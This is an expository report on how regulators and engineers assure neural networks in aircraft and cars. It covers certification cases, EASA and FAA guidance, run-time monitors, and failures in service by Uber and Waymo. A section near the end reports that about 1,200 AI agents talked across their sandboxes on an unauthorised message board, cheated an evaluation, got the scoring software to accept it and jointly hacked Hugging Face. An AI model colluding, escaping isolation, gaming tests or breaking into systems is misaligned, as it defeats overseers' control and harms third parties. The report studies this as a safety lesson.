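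Collins Aerospace took a simpler Level D function, Recommended Cruise Level, to the FAA. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, Kyle Ford of Collins said at a conference panel that the function offered no new capability. The company wanted to test the certification route, and worked with the FAA for more than a year.

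Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which settles how an applicant can address a question that existing guidance does not answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being a small part of a larger software product did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

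Cofer explains that Level D treats software as a black box. The developer tests whether the software meets its requirements, but provides little detail about the implementation and none about unintended functions. Collins could also supply the operational design domain, the datasets and the basic architecture, but nobody had to explain what individual neurons do.

Engineers can justify treating the network as a black box if they have established that no possible output could cause more than minor harm. If the adviser recommends a poor altitude, for example, the pilot can reject it. The engineers therefore do not need to know whether the network has a hidden behaviour.

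This argument depends on the pilot remaining able and willing to reject bad advice. If another manufacturer connected the same network directly to an autopilot, the argument would fail and the safety assessment would have to start again, even though the test results would be unchanged.

Ford told the panel that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it is implemented. That fairly describes what DO-178C requires at Level D, but the standard requires more at Levels A to C. Ford also pointed out that the network no longer learns once installed and always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but the altitude limiter still makes the same error every time at 31,217 feet.

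Collins could probably produce stronger evidence for this function if it had to. The older algorithm can calculate the right answer for test inputs on the ground, so testers have an oracle. Cofer includes the choice of flight level among functions with a simple domain, where engineers may be able to show that unintended functions are absent. They could test a very dense grid of inputs, or round each input to a value that was in the training data. Cofer suggests that small networks with a few numerical inputs could qualify even at Level A, given such evidence and a rigorous development process.

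Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the types of evidence that an authority accepted for a network, but they give no error rates, so their account provides little information about how well the network performs. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins.

### The Overarching Properties at Level A

A failure in a Level A system could be catastrophic, so the pilot's judgement is no longer enough. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical example of such a system. Most of the team works at GE Aerospace. The FAA paid for the study, but the study does not represent FAA policy.

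The system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown, for example when the pilot is incapacitated. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed an input filter and a network. The filter is supposed to reject off-nominal images. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends a correction to the autopilot.

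The example network comes from earlier research. Its developers reduced each camera image to 8 by 16 pixels so that the proof tool Marabou could analyse the network. They trained it on 179,327 images from a simulated runway, all from a camera on the right wing. The error in the next table combines distance and angle, so it can't be converted into metres, but it shows how much lighting affects the network's accuracy.

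| Training images | Error in the morning | Error in the afternoon | Error under cloud | Error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all conditions helped a great deal, but the error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions.

Paul and colleagues argue for safety with the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA as an alternative to a fixed list of objectives. A developer has to show three properties:

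- **Intent:** the written description of the system's behaviour captures what its users and other stakeholders want, correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The framework leaves the choice of evidence to the developer. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied the framework to a system that automatically identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers. It helped them find several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt an argument.

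Innocuity does the job that structural coverage supports in DO-178C, but it is less strict. An unrequested function can stay in the system if it is harmless. Normally an engineer would list the unrequested parts and examine the effect of each one. Nobody can make such a list for a network, so Paul and colleagues argue indirectly:

1. Any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect counts as a failure condition, even if it is only the ordinary inaccuracy expected of a network.
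2. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition.
3. For every failure condition, there is a requirement that mitigates it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.
4. Suppose that an unrequested part of the network could still cause an unacceptable effect. By step 1, this would be a failure condition, so engineers would have identified and mitigated it. The supposition contradicts itself, so no such part exists.

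The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the evidence for steps 2 and 3. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that an assessment has found all failure conditions. In their own assessment, they list two for the network (sensitivity to disturbed images, and inputs unlike the training data) and say others exist.

Step 2 is easier to defend if engineers describe failures by their effects. The network produces only two numbers, so "the distance or the angle is dangerously wrong" covers every harmful value, whatever its cause. "No output" covers the remaining case. But the mitigation in step 3 must then work for every cause of a wrong number, including causes nobody has thought of.

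The mitigations in the example do not achieve this. One requirement is that the training data cover all known variations that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. It doesn't address unknown variations, and it constrains the data but doesn't guarantee how the trained network will behave.

The input filter has a similar weakness, since Paul and colleagues leave open how to define "off-nominal" for camera images. A strict filter creates another hazard. If fog causes all three filters to reject their images, the aircraft loses its steering information, a loss that the safety assessment also classifies as catastrophic.

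The last protection is the comparison of the three estimates. The flight management system has to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If two networks make the same mistake and the third is right, two estimates still agree, so the system doesn't have to announce a failure. If darkness causes the same error in all three, they agree on a wrong answer. The requirement also doesn't specify what the aircraft should do after the announcement, which matters in the version with no human supervisor.

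The length of a cycle also matters, because the requirement sets no time limit. At the training images' rate of one frame per second, ten cycles would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres. A real system would presumably run faster.

The example also has problems with Intent. The network is required to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but the requirement doesn't state a permitted error, so a tester couldn't decide whether an estimate five degrees off passes. No listed requirement calls for the network to estimate the distance from the centreline, so that half of its output is an unrequested function under DO-178C's definition. The requirements are illustrative, and engineers could easily correct both problems, but the innocuity argument would not have revealed them.

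Paul and colleagues acknowledge open questions, including how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. An innocuity argument at Level A requires answers to all three.

One of their rules is that the data and activities used to develop a network must be separate from those used to approve it, so that neither influences the other. Adopting this rule would immediately improve other projects. The sign reader's developers repeatedly tested and retrained it, so they would satisfy the rule only if they then tested it on new images.

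### Collision avoidance with a monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance is meant to prevent harm from any unintended behaviour a network may contain. Boeing and Collins tried it with a network that plans a route around another aircraft, the intruder. The project was research for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the developers did not assign the network a design assurance level.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a neural network by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters. The network receives the speeds and headings of its own aircraft and an intruder, and the distances and directions to the intruder and the destination. The system uses the network's decisions to build a route of 20 points, spaced 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds. The simulation assumed a single intruder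 that never changed course and whose position the system knew perfectly.

The aircraft avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. Boeing also demonstrated the system in 2021 with a Cessna Caravan at an airport in Washington state. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that a network that failed this often needed a safety monitor.

In the flight demonstration, the network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance route. Collins's software predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and chose between the routes. According to Cofer, the cases included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network.

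To argue that this arrangement is safe, engineers have to show the following:

- The monitor recognises every dangerous plan early enough.
- The switch to the backup works.
- The backup is safe from any situation in which the switch can happen.
- The sensors and the assumptions about other aircraft are good enough for the monitor and backup to do their jobs.

None of these claims is about the network's weights. The monitor, switch and backup can be ordinary programs with written requirements and meaningful structural coverage, so engineers can verify them by established methods. In an earlier ground demonstration, Collins generated the switching logic from a formal specification, with a proof that the logic was correct (Cofer gives the details).

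That demonstration used the camera network trained only on morning images. Separate monitors used GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The system relied on the monitor with the highest confidence, and slowed or stopped the aircraft if it seemed likely to drift too far. The monitor intervened in the afternoon run and kept the aircraft safe.

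In the altitude limiter example, the errors a monitor catches depend on its rule. A monitor that checks whether the output lies between 0 and 40,000 feet would accept the faulty output of 0. One that rejects any target below the surrounding terrain would catch it in most places. A monitor that calculates the correct output for every request would catch every error, but it would make the network unnecessary.

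The monitor has to predict a conflict before the aircraft are close, because the backup needs time to act. In Boeing's simulation, the aircraft could turn by at most 3 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn took at least 30 seconds. An intruder flying at 50 metres per second, the slowest speed in the simulation, covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, the prediction may be wrong for both routes.

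Leaving aside harm from unnecessary switches, the chance that an encounter ends badly is

P(unsafe encounter) = P(network's plan is unsafe) × P(monitor or backup fails, given an unsafe plan)

If a network produces an unsafe plan in 2 per cent of encounters and the target is one unsafe encounter in a million, the monitor and backup can fail on no more than one unsafe plan in 20,000. To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to see them handle about 60,000 unsafe plans without a failure. The normal network would take about three million encounters to produce that many.

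With an intentionally defective network whose plans are all unsafe, this test needs only 60,000 simulated encounters. But the result applies to the real network only if the two networks' unsafe plans are similar. The monitor can easily catch a network that steers straight at the intruder but may have more trouble with one that turns slightly too late. Cofer's account of the flights shows that engineers can test the monitor this way, but it does not give the number of successful and missed interventions.

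Any backup would also fail in some of the cases where Boeing's system failed. In most of them, according to Osipychev and colleagues, the aircraft began so close together that a conflict was inevitable. To exclude these cases, a safety argument needs evidence that the system will receive its warning early enough. Other failures may be avoidable, such as not turning away from an oncoming intruder, which Collins later found with Marabou.

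Run-time assurance detects only violations of the rules programmed into the monitor. A monitor that checks only the distance to other aircraft will accept a route through a storm. Engineers can add storms to the requirements, as Collins did, but the monitor will still miss any hazard the requirements omit. If the network, the monitor and the backup share position data, an error in that data could affect all three.

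The backup also has drawbacks. A monitor that intervenes too often makes the network useless, and stopping on a runway can be dangerous, so Collins's taxiing system slowed the aircraft first when it could. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the network. A collision avoidance monitor can calculate distances from reported positions, but a monitor for a network that recognises pedestrians would have to detect pedestrians itself or rely on another sensor that can.

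## What regulators and standards bodies accept as evidence

Regulators' guidance reflects expert judgement about which evidence is good enough, but for neural networks the experts have had few approved systems to learn from. In Europe, EASA publishes detailed objectives for developers, while the FAA in the United States prefers to agree on the evidence project by project. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that both authorities could adopt.

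Both authorities endorsed the concerns raised in the committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). This Statement of Concerns assessed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it warned that gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which is hard to predict and detect with conventional verification.

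None of the three has dropped structural coverage, because the program that runs a network is still ordinary software and developers verify it as such. The new schemes add other evidence to replace what coverage no longer provides.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Highest level | What takes over from structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | C | Coverage of the requirements and the ODD, plus methods for explaining the model |
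| FAA | Agreement project by project | Starts with low-risk uses | Measurements of six characteristics of the trained model |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | C | Checks on the data, the training and the trained model |

### EASA's learning assurance

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) adds "learning assurance" to conventional assurance. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and withstands adverse conditions. They verify the network after training and again after converting it into software for the aircraft.

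The objectives start with the data. Developers write requirements for its origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness. They keep separate datasets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. EASA warns that they may need a new test set if they change the network because of its test results. EASA may relax the separation for low-criticality systems. That could cover the Level D version of the airport-sign reader, which its developers retrained until it passed, but it is less likely to cover the braking version at Level C.

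Completeness and representativeness can conflict. To check completeness, developers can divide each ODD parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Ten parameters with five ranges each give about 9.8 million combinations, and EASA concedes that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement. Representative data matches the frequencies of real operation. If fog occurs in one hour out of a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 images has about ten foggy ones, too few to show much about how the network performs in fog. Adding a thousand more foggy images makes the set more complete but less representative, so the developer has to reweight any failure rate calculated from it.

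Developers must also state a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network can perform in use than in development. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the network's design is: the largest number of inputs to which networks of that design can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. With d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the error rate in use could be 23 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large models, such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

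For now, EASA suggests using a large test set to bound the gap between a network's measured and true error rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 test examples limit this gap to one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the network. This method is practical, but it has the usual limits of black-box statistics.

For stability, EASA gives an exact condition:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

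Here δ limits the disturbance to the input and ε limits the change in output. The altitude limiter fails near 31,217 feet for any sensible ε. Developers have to verify stability across the whole ODD, including at singular points, where a function stops being smooth. In a ReLU network, these are the inputs where a neuron switches on or off. The five-neuron limiter has five singular points, at 0, 31,216, 31,217, 31,218 and 40,000 feet, and testing them all would expose the fault.

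An engineer can find those five altitudes by reading the weights, so structural analysis would improve the tests. The method does not scale well, because the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and their switching points form surfaces with infinitely many points.

Robustness tests cover adverse conditions, such as snow or fog inside the ODD and inputs unlike the training data. They also include adversarial cases, which EASA says developers do not derive from the requirements. DO-178C, by contrast, ties every test case to a requirement. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations.

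Requirements-based verification changes the least. Developers test the trained model against its requirements, then test it again on the aircraft's computer with the real sensors connected. They also confirm that the test cases cover every requirement.

### Covering the operating conditions instead of the code

At the end of this process, developers check that their verification was complete. EASA says this step supports "confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour", which is almost the wording of DO-178C, but the evidence is different. Developers show that their tests cover the requirements, the whole ODD for stability, and every pair of ODD parameters for performance.

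Covering every pair of ranges takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. Ten parameters with five ranges each have 1,125 such pairs, and one test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. But those tests could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as darkness, rain and a dirty lens.

Even complete coverage of the ODD does not show which parts of the network the tests have exercised. If developers divide the altitude limiter's domain into 40 ranges of 1,000 feet, one test in each range achieves full coverage but can still miss the fault at 31,217 feet. Developers can use gaps in ODD coverage to find untested conditions, but not to find functions in the network that nobody requested.

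EASA defines unintended behaviour as "Unexpected operations of a system in ways contrary to intended functionality." The limiter's fault fits this definition but not the FAA's. EASA's definition is still narrower than DO-178C's, because a harmless extra function may not be contrary to what the developers intended.

The *Concept Paper* also expects development explainability to help show that a model has no unintended behaviour. Development explainability means information that helps engineers and authorities understand how the model produces its results. The paper's illustrative examples include two forms of structural analysis: finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, and producing saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an answer. EASA asks developers only to identify and document suitable methods, and sets no pass mark.

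EASA's concept of "novelty" comes closer to finding missing requirements. A novelty is an input that seems to be inside the ODD only because the ODD's description lacks a parameter. Suppose the developers of the runway network trained on morning images had written an ODD that did not mention the time of day. An afternoon image would be a novelty, and detecting it could lead them to add that parameter. However, someone has to notice that the image is different, whereas a coverage tool finds untested code automatically.

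EASA also asks developers who buy a ready-made model to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. This resembles DO-178C's treatment of deactivated code but is harder to apply to a network. A developer who needs a classifier only to recognise aircraft can discard its output for dogs, but the weights that help it recognise dogs may also affect its output for aircraft.

EASA acknowledges that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of its objectives. Where developers can't fully meet an objective, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The system must also monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD and whether its outputs and confidence are within set limits.

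### From guidance to European rules

Issue 02 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a network on labelled examples, and adds some objectives for learning without labels. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). It does not cover Boeing's collision-avoidance network, because that network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

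The proposed Issue 03 would fill that gap. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent. A runway-alignment system that took over without human supervision would fall under Level 3. EASA released the document in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August.

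EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). That makes it closer to Issue 02 than to Issue 03. EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

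The proposal is not yet binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA can use the *Concept Paper* to set conditions for individual projects.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new assurance methods, because nobody can trace its weights to higher-level requirements. It treats implementing the model in software as conventional engineering.

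The roadmap states that one kind of evidence is unlikely to suit every use of AI. It favours experience with low-risk projects, supported by extensive stress testing of the network and further tests of the whole system and aircraft. It also calls innocuity, one of the Overarching Properties, the largest challenge for AI, partly because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviours well enough to analyse their effects.

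The FAA has been more specific about trained models in meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects applicants to write requirements and then show that the deployed system meets them. The altitude limiter illustrates what each characteristic can reveal.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Altitude limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Wrong at one altitude in 40,001 |
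| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Outputs above 40,000 feet are "unintended" if the ODD stops there, even when correct |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error in use | 0.78 feet on average, if all altitudes are equally likely |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | After 1,000 clean random tests, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 3 in 1,000 |
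| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Up to 31,218 feet for a one-foot change |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the data | A value every eight feet may look complete but misses the fault |

An average error below one foot looks excellent for an altitude system, but the worst-case sensitivity is unacceptable. The result therefore depends on whether the applicant's requirements limit the average or the worst case. The worst case is difficult to measure without a proof or an exhaustive test. A tester who compared 1,000 random altitudes with their immediate neighbours would have only about a 7 per cent chance of finding the fault.

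The FAA objects that the draft ARP6983 / ED-324 emphasises how developers produce a network over how the deployed network performs. The objection is serious because DO-178C also prescribes a process but includes a measurement of the finished code, structural coverage. When that measurement stops being informative, a scheme that adds only more process loses one of its main checks on the product.

### The unfinished joint standard

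Developers using the draft standard verify their data and the trained model, then check that the model keeps its performance when it is converted into aircraft software or hardware. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only for supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It excludes information security and human factors.

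In what amounts to a reply to the FAA, the slides also describe the standard as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. That claim is too strong, because the altitude limiter gives the right answer more than 99.997 per cent of the time, yet its safety depends on what happens at the one remaining altitude. A performance threshold would help only if it also limited the worst error or how often dangerous errors may occur.

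The first issue of the standard stops at Level C, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns a higher level. The slides describe this limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties", while Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, had not agreed on guidance for Levels A or B. EASA also stops at Level C, citing little operational experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

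These explanations are consistent with the limits of testing and structural coverage, but coverage is already uninformative at Level C. Stopping at Level C reflects caution about the consequences of failure. No experiment has shown that the new evidence is adequate at Level C but inadequate at Level B.

For air traffic systems, which have their own criticality scales, the draft standard accepts software one level more critical than EASA's Issue 02 does. EASA is stricter about unsupervised learning, which it initially accepts only at the equivalent of Level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to establish.

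The committee set a June 2026 target for publishing ED-324 while it was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples should follow by the end of June 2027, along with a study of what reinforcement learning would require. EASA had already worried that the standard might arrive too late to support its rules.

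### Road vehicles

Road-vehicle documents also combine evidence about development with evidence about the finished system. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses safety throughout AI development and deployment. SAE International's J3321, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), is narrower and describes general methods for verifying and validating AI components that run in the vehicle or help engineers develop it.

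J3321 is an information report with no mandatory requirements, so a manufacturer can use its methods but cannot cite compliance with it as proof that a car is safe. Developers increasingly use generative AI to write code and create data, scenes and tests, and J3321 says that they must verify these steps too. Generated material can be wrong, as the invalid driving scenes in *RBT4DNN* show, and this problem also matters in aviation.

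### Tested behaviour or evidence about development

Some engineers would judge a system by its tested behaviour, regardless of how its developers built it. Kyle Ford of Collins took this position about features such as the cruise-altitude adviser. Passengers depend on the finished network, and a careful development process does not guarantee a good network. For example, Cheng and colleagues' five driving networks differed widely in worst-case behaviour despite sharing the same checked data.

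The FAA's roadmap leaves room for judging some trained systems by their behaviour alone, but does not accept that this is enough for all of them. It proposes that industry write a standard for validating black-box algorithms, but only for trained systems where a black-box strategy is adequate, and it sets no date. It also plans research into how effective black-box validation is.

EASA wants to open the "AI black box" as much as practicable. The best argument for examining the learning process is that an assessor who cares only about behaviour still needs some development records to interpret test results. The assessor cannot tell from a network's outputs whether its developers trained it on the test images, or how many times they changed it after seeing the results. Even the FAA's six characteristics include data completeness, which nobody can measure from the deployed network alone.

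The demand for evidence about a model's internals has less practical support so far, given the results from *AuditBench* and the experiments on neuron coverage. EASA's explainability objective is a reasonable research direction, but a developer could meet it with a method that has never found an unintended function. However, an authority that dropped the objective would have few other ways to look for behaviour beyond the requirements and the tested conditions.

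A manufacturer that wants approval in both the US and the EU currently has to satisfy both approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could cost enough to keep machine learning off aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing US–EU safety agreement. All three work for companies that would save money this way. But joint projects would also let the two authorities assess the same network and see whether their different kinds of evidence lead to the same decision.

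## Failures observed in operation

A documented failure in service can show which evidence was missing when authorities assessed the system before it entered service. Perhaps nobody wrote the requirement, or the requirement existed but nobody tested the condition, or the fault was visible only inside the network.

| Failure | Requirement | Testing | Examining the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Missing for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | A staged crossing could have exposed the hazard | Not needed to find the hazard |
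| Waymo cars at school buses, 2025 | Present, but in conflict with another aim | Tests of a new software release missed the conflict | Probably not needed for the original fault |
| Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Present | Failures continued after a fix | Possibly needed where cars did not recognise a closure |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Apparently missing for cooperation between agents | Testing agents one at a time could not show it | Unknown |

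### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

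| Seconds before impact | Label the system gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
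| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its previous positions. It discarded those positions whenever the label changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It could predict that someone would cross between junctions only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. The NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

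The requirements for Uber's automated driving system did not cover people crossing between junctions, although this situation was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Uber allowed the system to drive on city streets at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night. A test with a person crossing between junctions could have exposed the problem, but a tester working only from the requirements had no reason to include one.

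Structural coverage would probably not have exposed the fault. If Uber wrote the rule for discarding an object's past positions as ordinary code, that code ran every time an object's label changed, so normal driving would have covered it. The fault was that necessary code was missing, which coverage generally does not detect.

The system had enough time to stop the car. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on automated braking. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

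Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which could have served as a simple run-time monitor. The remaining protection was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

The timeline does not show why the labels kept changing, and finding out might require examining the classifier. But Uber could reduce the danger without knowing the cause. After the crash, it changed the system to keep an object's previous positions when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

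### Conflicting aims at a school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, required its cars to stop for school buses. In autumn 2025, some of them stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo reported the fault to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published the report as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

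The cars also had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software classified a car as blocking a bus, the car moved off. Each aim was reasonable, but the software sometimes prioritized the wrong one.

This feature had been present for some time, but the fault appeared only after Waymo changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car was blocking the bus it had stopped for. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed their effect on stopping.

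Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. A fault that appears so soon should be common enough to find in simulation if each test continues until the bus retracts its stop arm. A test that ended once the car stopped would have counted as a pass. Waymo instead found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses.

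Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The conflict between aims explains the behaviour Waymo identified in 2025 but may not explain the later incidents.

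### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of 13 cases in which its cars entered construction zones, which are off-nominal scenes that every driver eventually meets. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

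Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car recognised the closure but prioritised another hazard, engineers can write a test for that conflict, as with the school buses. If it did not recognise the closure, they need to know which features it missed, and examining the network might help.

The June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, changing the priorities, and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible because a car can do it without being certain that it is in one. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

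The failures then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts this as the second halt of the year in California.

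The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. Keeping the cars off freeways narrows the ODD and prevents the failure even if nobody understands its cause. Waymo's cars had earlier had trouble with floods. On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Detection worked in that case, so a test of the car's response could have exposed the fault. Waymo also narrowed the ODD then, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps as an interim measure (NHTSA, 2026).

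Another November recall concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The requirement to obey officers needed testing in situations where an officer gives a signal and is then hidden, for example by a passing van.

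### Agents that cooperated without permission

Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a computer) jointly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they did so. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

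About 1,200 agents communicated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, even though they were running in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). They found a general way to cheat on an evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

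Any reasonable specification forbids breaking into another company's computers, so a requirement covered that outcome. Nobody appears to have specified what an agent should do if it finds a way to contact other agents that are supposed to be isolated from it. Testers cannot observe what an agent does in that situation by running one agent at a time, however many tests they run.

The number of agents also matters. If one agent in a thousand would start such a collaboration, a hundred separate tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such agent, while a group of 1,200 would have about a 70 per cent chance. Once that agent shares its method, the others don't need to discover it themselves.

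METR's investigators could study the agents' actions and written reasoning, but not everything that led to them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to answer questions such as whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Until someone answers these questions, nobody can say whether examining the models beforehand would have given a warning.

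### What 271 million miles can establish

Despite these failures, the overall safety record is good. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

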